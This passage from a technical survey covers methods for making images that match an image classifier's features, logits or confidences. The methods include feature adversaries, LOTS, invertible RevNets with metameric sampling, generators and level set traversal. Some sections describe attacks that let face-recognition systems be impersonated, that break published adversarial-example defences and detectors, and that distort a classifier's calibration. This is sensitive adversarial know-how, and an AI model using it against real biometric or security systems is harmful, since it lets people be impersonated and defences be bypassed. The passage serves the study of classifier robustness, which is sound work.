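| δ (out of 255) | Remaining distance, second convolutional layer | Remaining distance, FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% |
| 15 | 57% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 6% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% |

At FC7 with δ = 10, an average of 12% of the distance remains, which is close by the standards of ordinary photographs. In 71 of 100 pairs, the three images with activations most similar to the result's were also the three most similar to the reference's. But the match is not exact, so a claim about lost information should report the remaining distance along with the predicted class.

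The second convolutional layer has 186,624 activations, more than the image has pixel values, so it is unsurprisingly harder to match. But the number of activations doesn't fully explain the difficulty. The search came no closer to matching the normalisation layer that follows, which has only 43,264 activations, than it did here, and it did better on the third convolutional layer, which has 64,896.

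In one control experiment, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the starting image, so they computed J once and never updated it. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance, while the full search reduced it to 50% or less for layers as early as the second convolutional layer. The derivatives evidently change a good deal even within a small bound, so the loop has to recompute them at every step. In another control, they ran the search on a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights. At FC7, 34% of the distance remained with δ = 5 and 12% with δ = 10, almost the same as for the trained network. They conclude that feature adversaries may be a property of the architecture and not of what the network learned.

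However, the match is specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the images on average, but usually assigned them to a class other than the reference image's.

The method also failed in some cases. On small images and handwritten digits, it sometimes needed a bound so loose that traces of the reference became visible. After CaffeNet was trained further on photographs labelled by style, the search often stopped far from the target at FC7, although matching the class scores, which is a weaker condition, remained easy. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the extra training distorted the FC7 features and made Euclidean distance a poor measure there.

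### LOTS

L-BFGS-B is expensive to run. Rozsa and colleagues replaced it with a plain loop that they call layerwise origin-target synthesis, or LOTS. It uses half the squared distance between the activations f(x) at any chosen layer and the target t, which has the gradient Jᵀ(f(x) − t), with J now the Jacobian of that layer. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that no pixel value moves by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale.
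2. Subtract the scaled gradient from the image and clip the result to the range 0–255.
3. Round a copy of the image to whole numbers and test whether the copy meets the goal.
4. If it does, return the copy. If not, continue from the unrounded image.

The algorithm needs to keep an unrounded image because most steps are small. If it rounded the image every time, a pixel value that moves by 0.2 per step would never change. In the unrounded image, that value has moved by 0.6 after three steps, so the rounded copy changes by 1. Because the algorithm tests the rounded copy, an ordinary image file can store the image it reports.

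LOTS has no perturbation bound. The changes stay small because the search stops as soon as it succeeds.

Rozsa and colleagues also attacked two systems that recognise a face by comparing its features with a stored average, one by Euclidean distance and the other by cosine distance. On both systems, the search succeeded for every person, meaning that it brought the distance below the acceptance threshold. They had set that threshold so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would pass. Meeting it is enough for impersonation, but a claim that two images have the same features needs a much tighter tolerance.

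### Penalties that favour natural images

A search that starts from noise usually ends with an image that still looks like noise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reported that gradient ascent and an evolutionary algorithm could each produce unrecognisable images that ImageNet classifiers labelled with near-certainty. Retraining the networks to recognise such images did not help much, because the researchers could then produce new ones that fooled the retrained networks.

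One remedy is to add terms to the loss that penalise unnatural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, minimise

R_range(x) + R_smooth(x) + C ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²,

where Φ₀ is the target pattern and C sets how much the match counts against the penalties. The range penalty grows with the sixth power of a pixel's intensity, and a hard limit stops any pixel at twice the typical intensity. The hard limit alone wasn't enough, because many pixels then drifted to the extremes.

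The smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation, a more common version, adds up their absolute values instead, but it left isolated spikes in the image. Squaring removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. Some searches also shifted the image by a few random pixels before each step, which generally gave crisper results.

Dividing the mismatch by ‖Φ₀‖² brings all the terms to around 1 for a reasonable image, even though activations at different layers differ greatly in size. Mahendran and Vedaldi had to tune the settings carefully for each type of target without this division, but when they used it, 300 steps from random noise were enough for every layer they tested. They tried L-BFGS-B and found no significant benefit for this task.

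For the three-pixel classifier, the exact matches are (1 + s, s, 1 − s). If the smoothness penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, it equals 1 + (1 − 2s)² for these matches. This is smallest at s = 0.5, so the smoothest match is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The penalty determines the position along the ignored direction, where the mismatch does not change.

The smoothness penalty also pulls the logits off target. If the search minimises half the squared mismatch plus λ/2 times the penalty, then with λ = 1 it ends at (1, 0.667, 0.667), whose logits are (1.667, 1.333) instead of the target (2, 1). With λ = 0.1 the logits are (1.917, 1.083). Each logit misses by λ/(1 + 2λ), so the search misses the target for any λ > 0.

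This gap did not matter to Mahendran and Vedaldi, who wanted to see what information the features contain. An exact match requires closing it, and the simplest way is to turn off the penalty and continue the descent. Starting from (1, 0.667, 0.667), plain descent leads to (1.333, 0.333, 0.667), which matches exactly and keeps some of the smoothness.

A penalty can also push the image towards different content. Style transfer, for example, searches for an image that matches the deep features of one image and the texture statistics of another. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest using this to produce very different images that share the same deep features. A search that starts from the reference image needs an extra objective, and such a penalty could provide it.

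### Logits, confidences or features

The choice of loss affects the strength of the gradient as well as the strictness of the match. Let p be the current confidences and q the target confidences. The derivative of the mean squared error on confidences with respect to logit k is

(2/K) pₖ [(pₖ − qₖ) − Σⱼ pⱼ(pⱼ − qⱼ)].

The factor pₖ makes this tiny for any class with a confidence near zero. If one class has nearly all the confidence, the terms in the bracket almost cancel for that class too. The gradient then nearly vanishes even if the confidences are far from the target.

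If two classes have logits (10, 0), the first has a confidence of 0.99995. When the target is equal confidences, the derivative of the confidence loss with respect to the first logit is about 0.000045. A search on logits can pursue the same goal with the target (0, 0), and the derivative of its loss is 10, about 220,000 times as large. At logits (20, 0), the derivative of the confidence loss falls to 0.000000002. If the logits differ by more than about 104, the smaller confidence becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient of the confidence loss.

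Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, avoids the worst of this problem. Its derivative with respect to the logits is p − q, which is about (0.5, −0.5) in the same example. But it gives almost no weight to classes with low confidence. For the earlier logits (10, −5, 0) and target logits (10, 0, −5), its largest derivative is about 0.000045, compared with 3.3 for the squared logit error.

Rozsa and colleagues still reached nearly all their one-hot targets by minimizing the squared error on the confidences. Their algorithm rescales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which probably made up for the small gradients. They also needed only the predicted class to be right, not the full pattern.

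Feature losses can fail when the features are taken after a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is −1, so its activation is 0, and the target activation is 3. A small change in the image leaves the activation at 0, so the neuron contributes nothing to the gradient despite the mismatch. It can turn on only as a side effect of changes that correct other neurons. Using the values before the ReLU solves the problem, and Rozsa and colleagues matched face features of this kind. ResNet features are less prone to the problem because each is an average over many positions in the image, and the gradient disappears only if the neuron is off at all of them.

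Some classifiers have unhelpful gradients everywhere. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences against sensitivity adversarial examples and broke all of them. One defence applied log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

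Another defence kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the loss jump. A standard attack with 400 steps found adversarial examples only by luck. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. This reduced accuracy to 0% for the standard version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, compared with the 13.1% and 50.0% that the defence's inventors had reported. These attacks were designed to cause wrong predictions, not to match a target pattern, but a matching search relies on the same gradients, so its failure on a network like this is weak evidence that no match exists.

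### Testing detectors and calibration

Some defences try to detect manipulated images from the classifier's outputs. Logit matching is a natural test for them because it gives a manipulated image the logits of an ordinary one. One of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the gaps between the logits change too much. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images with either unusually high confidence or unusually little resistance to noise, and the detector picks up both.

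They chose an ordinary image of another class and used gradient descent within the same bound to match its logits. Every resulting image fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When the search matched the logits on average over noisy copies of the image, the detector caught none, even though it mistakenly rejects some ordinary images. They expect logit matching to work less well if the detector relies on an adversarially trained classifier, because Engstrom and colleagues found the representations of such models hard to match.

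A calibration attack changes a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted label. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. One can start from an ordinary image and use its own logits, multiplied by a positive constant, as the target. A constant above 1 raises the confidence in the predicted class and a constant below 1 lowers it, while the ranking of the classes stays the same. It may be impossible to match the scaled logits exactly, but the attack only has to widen or narrow the gap between the top logit and the others.

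Small changes to pixel values can greatly change the gap between two logits because their effects add up over the whole image. To first order, changing each pixel value by at most ε can change the gap by up to ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the gap with respect to the pixel values. If those derivatives average 0.001 in absolute value on a 224 by 224 color image, a bound of 8/255 allows a change of about 4.7. With two classes, that could raise a confidence of 0.73 to 0.997.

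None of this affects accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right with an average confidence of 0.80, and an attack raises the average to 0.99 without changing any predictions. The classifier still gets 80 right, but it is overconfident by 19 percentage points. The attacked images are neither sensitivity nor invariance adversarial examples of the originals, because the prediction and the class people see both stay the same.

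## Constructing a matching image without iterative search

Gradient descent takes many steps and usually leaves some difference from the target pattern. If a classifier is invertible, running it backwards once produces a matching image. Jacobsen and colleagues built such a classifier, the fully invertible RevNet, and made most of their examples with it.

### A classifier that discards nothing

An invertible, or bijective, network returns as many numbers as it receives, and no two images give the same output. The fully invertible RevNet returns 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value in the image. The softmax uses only the first 1,000, which are the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues call the logits z_s, for "semantic", and the other 149,528 entries z_n, for "nuisance". The z_n entries do not affect the prediction, but together with the logits they determine the image completely.

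Earlier invertible classifiers, called i-RevNets, ended with a linear layer that had no inverse. The fully invertible RevNet leaves this layer out. Its ImageNet version applies a discrete cosine transform to the last feature maps, which separates smooth variation from fine detail, and takes the logits from the smooth components. This works much like the average pooling at the end of a ResNet, but it is reversible.

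The main building block is the coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, a and b, and computes

a′ = a, b′ = b + t(a).

Subtracting t(a′) from b′ undoes the step. The function t can be an ordinary neural network with no inverse, because the backward pass also runs t forwards. This kind of coupling layer is called additive. An affine coupling layer also multiplies b by a non-zero scale s(a), so the backward pass has to divide by s(a). Later layers mix the parts, so every value eventually changes.

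The three-pixel classifier from the previous section has the logits z₁ = x₁ + x₃ and z₂ = x₂ + x₃. A third output, z₃ = x₃, turns it into an additive coupling layer that keeps x₃ and adds it to the other two pixels. The inverse is x₃ = z₃, x₁ = z₁ − z₃ and x₂ = z₂ − z₃.

### Metameric sampling

Jacobsen and colleagues construct a matching image from two existing ones and call the method metameric sampling:

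1. Run the reference image through the network and keep its logits z_s.
2. Run a destination image through the network and keep its ignored entries z̃_n.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards to get F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

With the three-pixel network, this gives:

| | Image | Logits | Ignored entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) | 0.5 |
| Destination | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 1) | 0.1 |
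| Result | (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) | (1, 0.8) | 0.1 |

The result has the reference's logits and the destination's third pixel, but it isn't the only match. If the third output were x₁ instead of x₃, the classifier would still be invertible and would give every image the same logits, but the same two images would produce (0.2, 0, 0.8). The result's appearance therefore depends both on the logits and on how the network encodes the information that the logits leave out.

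### Rounding errors and pixel limits

Running a network backwards and then forwards returns the original vector, so in exact arithmetic the constructed image has the same logits as the reference. But computers round numbers, and some networks magnify the rounding errors enormously.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) give an example in which every affine layer multiplies a value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Inverting each layer multiplies by 10, so after ten layers an initial rounding error is ten billion times as large. They also trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10. The additive and affine versions had nearly the same test accuracy (89.73% and 89.07%), but the additive version reconstructed images with an error of 0.043, while the affine version produced infinite values. Adding a term to the training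 loss that kept the inverse stable reduced the affine version's error to about 0.001 without reducing its accuracy.

A network that reconstructs ordinary images well may still fail on unusual ones. Behrmann and colleagues tested Glow, an invertible image generator trained on CIFAR-10. It produced no infinite values for CIFAR-10 images, but it did for 37% of texture photographs and every image of random noise. *Conditional Invertible Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2021) also reports severe artefacts on unseen images from networks with affine layers, even when training had looked stable, and recommends additive layers. The fully invertible RevNet for ImageNet uses additive layers in its first three stages and affine layers in the last.

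An image with visible reconstruction artefacts may still have the right logits, because a layer that magnifies errors when inverted shrinks them in the forward pass. The only way to know is to run the finished image through the classifier and compute the difference between its logits and the target logits.

This check should come after clipping and rounding the pixel values, because the inverse can produce values outside the valid range. In the three-pixel example, a destination image whose third pixel is 0.9 leads to (0.1, −0.1, 0.9). Clipping changes this to (0.1, 0, 0.9), which raises the second logit from 0.8 to 0.9.

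### Why a match may look unnatural

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the constructed images would follow the distribution of real images if the logits and the ignored entries were statistically independent, but in a trained network they usually are not. Combining the logits of a "3" with the ignored entries of a "7" may give a vector that no real image produces, and training does not determine what the inverse of such a vector should look like. The ImageNet results still looked close to natural photographs, with occasional coloured artefacts.

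The results can be much worse. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, built a different invertible classifier, with 90.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They paired images with sensitivity adversarial examples made from them, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.0314 (8/255), and swapped the logits within each pair. None of the recombined images looked plausible, and many were unrecognisable, although the two originals in each pair looked almost the same. An oracle would assign these images to the garbage class.

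Bai and colleagues then fixed the logits and searched over the ignored entries for a result closer to the original image. To save time, they measured closeness just before the last block of the network, so each search took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.32 for PGD, a standard gradient attack. The images changed more than they did with PGD, by an average L2 distance of 9.6 compared with 1.5, and some were badly distorted. They chose logits that would produce wrong predictions, but the same method would suit invariance adversarial examples, since the logits stay exact whatever values the search gives the ignored entries.

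### Tests on spheres, digits and photographs

A failure in a poor classifier would be of little interest, so the accuracy of the invertible network matters. Jacobsen and colleagues compare its error on the ImageNet validation set with that of other networks:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully invertible RevNet | 29.50% | 11.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| VGG-19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
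| i-RevNet | 26.70% | not given |
| ResNet-50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |

The network is about as accurate as a ResNet-18, and its error rate is almost five percentage points higher than a ResNet-50's. It is a reasonable classifier for 2018, though not one of the best.

The first test used the two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. The trained network classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Jacobsen and colleagues then examined its predictions on two-dimensional slices of the input space. A slice through two random data points showed nothing unusual. In a slice through a data point and an image made from it by metameric sampling, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A point's distance from the origin gives its true class, so checking this result requires no human judgement.

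They also trained a second classifier on only the ignored entries. It too reached 100% accuracy, and it did not have the same fault in the slice where the original classifier failed. The ignored entries therefore contained information about the class that the logits lacked.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the constructed images looked like the destination image while keeping the reference's logits. When Jacobsen and colleagues fixed the logits and moved the ignored entries step by step from one digit's values to another's, the first digit gradually turned into the second. They show this with example pictures, including a random batch for ImageNet, but don't report how often people see the destination's class.

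In an invertible network, any values for the entries that the classifier ignores give a matching image. Surprisingly, these entries determine what the picture shows. On MNIST, a classifier given only these entries had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% obtained from the logits.

### Whether ordinary classifiers share the fault

Jacobsen and colleagues claim that the same failure occurs in ordinary networks. Their direct evidence is the gradient search on a ResNet-152, which is weaker evidence than the exact construction because they don't report how closely the search matched the target outputs.

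They also argue from the similarity between ResNets and i-RevNets. Earlier studies had found that the two behave alike at several levels of processing, and that ResNets are themselves invertible under mild conditions. But two networks can process images similarly and still differ in what information their logits leave out. They cite a more relevant result from Gilmer and colleagues, who found that a network trained on the spheres problem can ignore up to 60% of the meaningful input dimensions and still classify almost perfectly.

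The free searches by Engstrom and colleagues independently support the claim, since they found such images for a standard ResNet-50 but not for an adversarially trained one. The claim therefore holds, at least approximately, for ResNets with standard training, but not all accurate classifiers have this fault.

### Why cross-entropy allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the training loss. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common digits, the label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. An invertible network loses no information, so the information in the image x splits into two parts:

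I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is what the ignored entries add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training increases only the first term on the right.

Suppose every training image contains two clues to its digit, the shape and a marker pixel, and either is enough to identify it. If the logits use only the marker, I(y; z_s) is already 3.32 bits and the last term is zero. Cross-entropy can't improve, so minimizing it doesn't require the network to use the shape. If the marker is missing at test time, the logits lose their information about the digit even though the shape is still in the image. This explains why training doesn't penalize such a classifier, but not why a network would end up using one clue rather than the other.

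The same information can also be split the other way:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

If the ignored entries contain no information about the label, the first term on the right is zero, and any use of class information has to involve the logits.

### Independence cross-entropy

The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, trains the network to remove class information from the ignored entries. Let p be the confidences computed from the logits, and let q be the confidences of a second classifier that sees only z_n. For one image with a label vector y (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), the loss is

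L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ + Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. Training the second classifier increases the second term by making q more accurate, while training the main network decreases it by making z_n less informative about the class. If q gives the true class a confidence of 0.99, the second term is about −0.01. If q gives all ten digits equal confidence, the term is about −2.30, so removing the class information from z_n lowers the loss by about 2.29.

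Jacobsen and colleagues add a likelihood term that encourages each ignored entry to follow its own normal distribution, independent of the logits. This stabilises training and helps separate the two.

Their theorem concerns images from a changed distribution, such as one in which the marker pixel is missing. It makes three assumptions:

1. On the training distribution, I(y; z_n) = 0.
2. The change does not make the ignored entries more informative about the label.
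3. After the change, I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s), so knowing the ignored entries does not make the logits more informative.

The third assumption excludes cases where the two parts are informative only in combination. For example, if z_s and z_n are coin tosses and the label indicates whether they match, neither toss alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it.

In the proof, the first two assumptions keep I(y; z_n) at zero after the change, so I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n). By the third assumption, this is at most I(y; z_s). The logits z_s can't contain more information about the label than the image they come from, so I(y; x) = I(y; z_s), and the logits contain all the class information in the changed images.

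As printed, the theorem equates the information in the logits after the change with the information in the original images. The proof doesn't establish this unless the change also preserves the total information about the label. That assumption is reasonable if the change removes only a marker and leaves the digit, but it fails if the change makes the digit harder to read.

The first assumption fails in the MNIST experiment. After the network was trained with the new loss, a classifier given the ignored entries still had a test error of 27.70%, while guessing would give about 90%. For ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that the ignored entries kept at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits of label information. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of this information, but they removed little more than half at best. A better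 classifier might show that more remained.

Metameric sampling gave a more encouraging result. In the example pictures from the retrained network, changing the ignored entries altered the style of a digit but not its identity. The test error with the new loss was 0.38%, almost the same as with cross-entropy. All these experiments used MNIST or variants of it, so they don't show whether the remedy would work on ImageNet.

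### shiftMNIST

To test the remedy under a changed distribution, Jacobsen and colleagues created shiftMNIST, a set of digit images with an extra clue to the class in the training data. In the binary version, the position of a single pixel near the left edge reveals the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the textured version, each digit has its own type of background during training, and the test images pair digits with backgrounds at random. A classifier that relies on these clues and ignores the digit's shape will do badly on the test images despite doing well in training.

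| Network and loss | Binary, error after the change | Textured, error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

All three networks had errors below 1% on images that contained the clue. With the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error after the change by 22.4 percentage points in the binary version and 13.7 in the textured one.

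The paper's "Difference" row gives larger improvements of 38.33 and 27.84 points. These figures compare the invertible network trained with the new loss to the ResNet trained with cross-entropy, so they combine the effects of the loss and the architecture. The binary figure is also miscalculated, since 73.80 − 34.73 is 39.07, not 38.33.

The new loss helps, but removing one pixel, which people would hardly notice, still raises the error to 34.73%, about ninety times the error on ordinary MNIST.

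### Generators trained on logits

One can train a second network to produce images from the logits of an ordinary classifier, which can't itself run backwards. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this for three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, an adversarially trained one and an Inception-V3. The trained generator takes the logits of a photograph and 120 random numbers and returns a 64 × 64 pixel image in a single forward pass.

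The generator is trained against a discriminator, a network that takes an image and a logit vector and returns a score. The score is higher when the image looks real and when it fits the logits. The discriminator receives real photographs paired with their own logits, and generated images paired with the logits used to make them. The generator learns to produce images that raise the discriminator's score.

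This procedure never runs a generated image through the classifier to compare the logits. The discriminator has to learn from examples which images go with which logits, so a high score from it doesn't guarantee a match.

Teterwak and colleagues mostly measured how closely the generated image resembled the original photograph. Four people each compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 photographs and preferred those from the adversarially trained ResNet to those from the standard one 76.5% of the time. The adversarially trained ResNet's reconstructions were also closer to the originals on an automatic measure of visual similarity. Neither comparison tests whether the classifier gives the original and the reconstruction the same outputs.

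The nearest thing to such a test is in the supplement, which describes running reconstructions back through the classifier and comparing only the predicted class, on 500 images from 50 classes:

| Classifier | Same class, original classified correctly | Same class, original misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
| Standard ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

About half the reconstructions of correctly classified photographs therefore do not achieve even the weakest kind of match. The paper reports no logit residuals for the others.

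When given the same logits but new random numbers, the generator changed the pose, size and position of objects and often produced mirror images. Teterwak and colleagues interpret these variations as information that the logits lack. This is plausible, particularly for mirror images, because training included mirrored photographs. But a pair of generated images shows an invariance of the classifier only if the classifier gives both images the same logits.

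Adding a constant to every logit leaves the confidences unchanged, but for the adversarially trained network it changed the contrast and sharpness of the generated image. If each image had the logits used to make it, these visibly different images would have identical confidences. The experiment only checked how the images looked, so it doesn't establish that their confidences match.

The generator is also poorly suited to finding invariance adversarial examples because its training rewards natural images that fit the logits, and these usually show the original object. It could still supply a starting image for gradient descent, which would then reduce the remaining mismatch in the logits.

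### Generators with a measured match

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a more powerful generator and measured how well its images matched. They adapted a diffusion model to take a classifier's features as input. The model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, but the number of steps is fixed and none of them uses the classifier's gradient. They generated 10,000 images for each of three classifiers and compared the results of using the last feature maps, which still record where things are in the image, with those of using the average over all positions.

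| Classifier | Cosine similarity, feature maps | Same top class, feature maps | Cosine similarity, averaged | Same top class, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

Even the best cosine similarity, 0.61, corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees between the two feature vectors, far from an exact match. Neukirch and colleagues consider the images made from averaged features too unreliable for studying a classifier's structure. These classifiers compute their logits from the averaged features, so the result is discouraging for matching logits the same way.

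Other classifiers recognised the original top class in the generated images about as often as the classifier that had supplied the features. SwinV2 did so in 80% of the images made from ConvNeXt features, compared with 76% for ConvNeXt itself. This suggests that the generator mostly reproduces the original object, which any good classifier would recognise. In contrast, other networks rarely assigned the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues to the reference image's class.

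### Combining an inverse with a generator

*Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its classifier consists of coupling blocks that keep b′ and discard a, so it reduces the image to 1,000 logits. To run a block backwards, an auxiliary network r predicts a from b′, and the block then solves for b. Running the block forwards again returns b′ whatever r predicts. Therefore, if pixel values are unrestricted, every logit vector, including an invented one, has an image that produces it exactly.

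The method uses this inverse inside a diffusion model. At each step, it takes the diffusion model's current estimate of the image, moves the classifier's logits for that estimate towards the target, leaves the parts the classifier discards unchanged, and runs the classifier backwards to get a corrected image. Moving the logits all the way to the target is the same operation as metameric sampling, with the current estimate as the destination image. The diffusion model then continues from the corrected image and makes it look more natural.

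The quality of r mattered a great deal. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced r's guess with zero, each correction still satisfied the equations exactly, but the final images drifted in colour, went black or filled with noise.

With the trained r, the images look natural but the match is no longer exact. On face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the classifier's outputs for the final image agreed with the target on 92.5% of the attributes, or about 37 of the 40. A likely reason is that the diffusion model keeps changing the image after each correction.

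The ImageNet results use a different measure, the overlap between the top five classes that an independent classifier gives the generated image and those it gives the original. The overlap averaged 49%. A rival method that guides the diffusion model by gradients scored up to 71.6%, although many of its images did not depict the target class. Neither figure measures the residual on the 1,000 logits that the method was meant to match.

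Ehrlich and colleagues also suggest training their network to imitate an existing classifier and then inverting the imitation. They acknowledge that the guarantee then applies only to the imitation. An image made this way still has to be tested on the original classifier to confirm that it matches.

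## Moving between two images while holding the confidence fixed

Balasubramanian and colleagues' Level Set Traversal starts from the reference image, which already has the right confidence, and gradually makes it look like a destination image. Each small step goes in a direction that hardly changes the confidence. The method doesn't require an invertible network or a trained generator.

### Steps at right angles to the gradient

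Let f(x) be the classifier's confidence in one class, and move the image a distance ε in a direction a of length 1. Then

f(x + εa) = f(x) + ε ∇f(x)·a + O(ε²).

If a is at right angles to the gradient, the middle term is zero, so only the last term can change the confidence. That term shrinks with the square of the step length.

If a curve γ(t) stays inside a level set of the confidence f, then f(γ(t)) is constant and its derivative, ∇f(γ(t))·γ′(t), is zero. The curve is therefore perpendicular to the gradient at every point. Ordinary adversarial attacks instead move along the gradient, where the confidence changes fastest.

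For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², whose level sets are circles. At (1, 0), f is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0). A step of 0.1 along the gradient raises f to 1.21, while a step of the same length at right angles raises it only to 1.01. Ten sideways steps of 0.1, recomputing the gradient each time, raise f to 1.1. A hundred sideways steps of 0.01 cover the same distance but raise f only to 1.01, which is why the method takes many small steps.

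For this to be useful, a step towards the destination image must still point roughly that way after we remove its gradient component. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a reason to expect this in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, they found 200 directions in which the boundary between classes curves most, and the classifier was far more sensitive to noise in these directions than to other noise. The difference between two random images had only 10% of its length in the space spanned by these directions, compared with 25% for a random direction and 64% for an adversarial perturbation.

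### One step of the algorithm

The search needs a reference image, a destination image and four settings: a scale η, a correction size ε, a confidence threshold δ and a maximum number of steps m. Each step works as follows:

1. Subtract the current image x from the destination image to get the difference Δ.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the reference image's class at x.
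3. Compute c = (g·Δ)/‖g‖², so that cg is the part of Δ that lies along the gradient.
4. Remove that part and scale the rest, which gives the sideways step η(Δ − cg).
5. Compute a small correction that raises the confidence. To do this, subtract εg from the previous correction and clip every entry to between −ε and ε.
6. Add the sideways step and the correction to x.
7. If the new image's confidence is more than δ below the reference image's, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise continue from the new image until m steps are complete.

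The loss is −log f(x), so its gradient is −∇f/f, a scalar multiple of the confidence gradient ∇f. Removing the component along one gradient therefore also removes the component along the other.

Suppose a two-pixel image starts at (0, 0) and its destination is (3, 4), with a gradient of (1, 0) and a scale of 0.5. The difference is (3, 4), so c = 3, the part along the gradient is (3, 0), and the rest is (0, 4). The step is half the rest, (0, 2), which moves the image to (0, 2). The next difference is (3, 2), which gives a step of (0, 1). If the gradient never changes, the image approaches (0, 4) and stays at least 3 away from the destination.

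In a real network the gradient changes, so the sideways steps slowly lower the confidence and the correction must restore it. The derivative of the loss with respect to the class's own logit is −(1 − p), where p is the confidence. Its size is 0.003 when p is 0.997 and 0.2 when p is 0.8, so the correction tends to grow stronger as the confidence falls.

The correction brings the image much closer to the destination image. In tests on 500 ImageNet images with a standard ResNet-50, the root mean square difference between the two, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.093 without the correction and 0.007 with ε = 0.0002. Without the correction, the confidence presumably often fell below the threshold before the image got close.

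The printed algorithm accumulates the correction as in step 5, while the accompanying text describes an exponential moving average. The algorithm also does not clip pixel values to the valid range, so anyone reproducing the method needs to clip the finished image and measure the confidence again.

Despite its name, Level Set Traversal doesn't hold the confidence exactly fixed. It doesn't correct a rise in confidence, and it tolerates a fall of up to δ. The images it finds therefore belong to a superlevel set, which contains every image whose confidence is at least a given value. A researcher who needs an exact match could move the final image along the gradient until its confidence equals the reference image's.

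### Holding every logit instead of one confidence

The logits can change even when one confidence is held fixed. The three-pixel classifier from earlier has logits z₁ = x₁ + x₃ and z₂ = x₂ + x₃. With two classes, the confidences depend only on z₁ − z₂ = x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (1, −1, 0). If the difference between the current image and the destination is (3, 0, 0), removing its component along the gradient leaves (1.5, 1.5, 0). Moving by this vector raises both logits by 1.5 and leaves both confidences unchanged.

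To hold all K logits, the step v must satisfy Jv = 0, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Among all such steps, the best is the one closest to Δ. Minimising ½‖v − Δ‖² under this condition gives v = Δ − Jᵀλ for some vector λ of K numbers. Multiplying by J and using Jv = 0 gives JJᵀλ = JΔ, so

v = Δ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹JΔ.

If J has one row g, the projection becomes Δ − g(g·Δ)/‖g‖², the formula in the algorithm. For the three-pixel classifier, the full projection gives (1, 1, −1), which changes neither logit. If the rows of J are linearly dependent, as in a ResNet-18, a pseudo-inverse must replace (JJᵀ)⁻¹. The correction must also change, because raising one confidence moves the logits away from the target t. Subtracting Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(z − t) from the image removes the accumulated error to first order and uses the same matrices.

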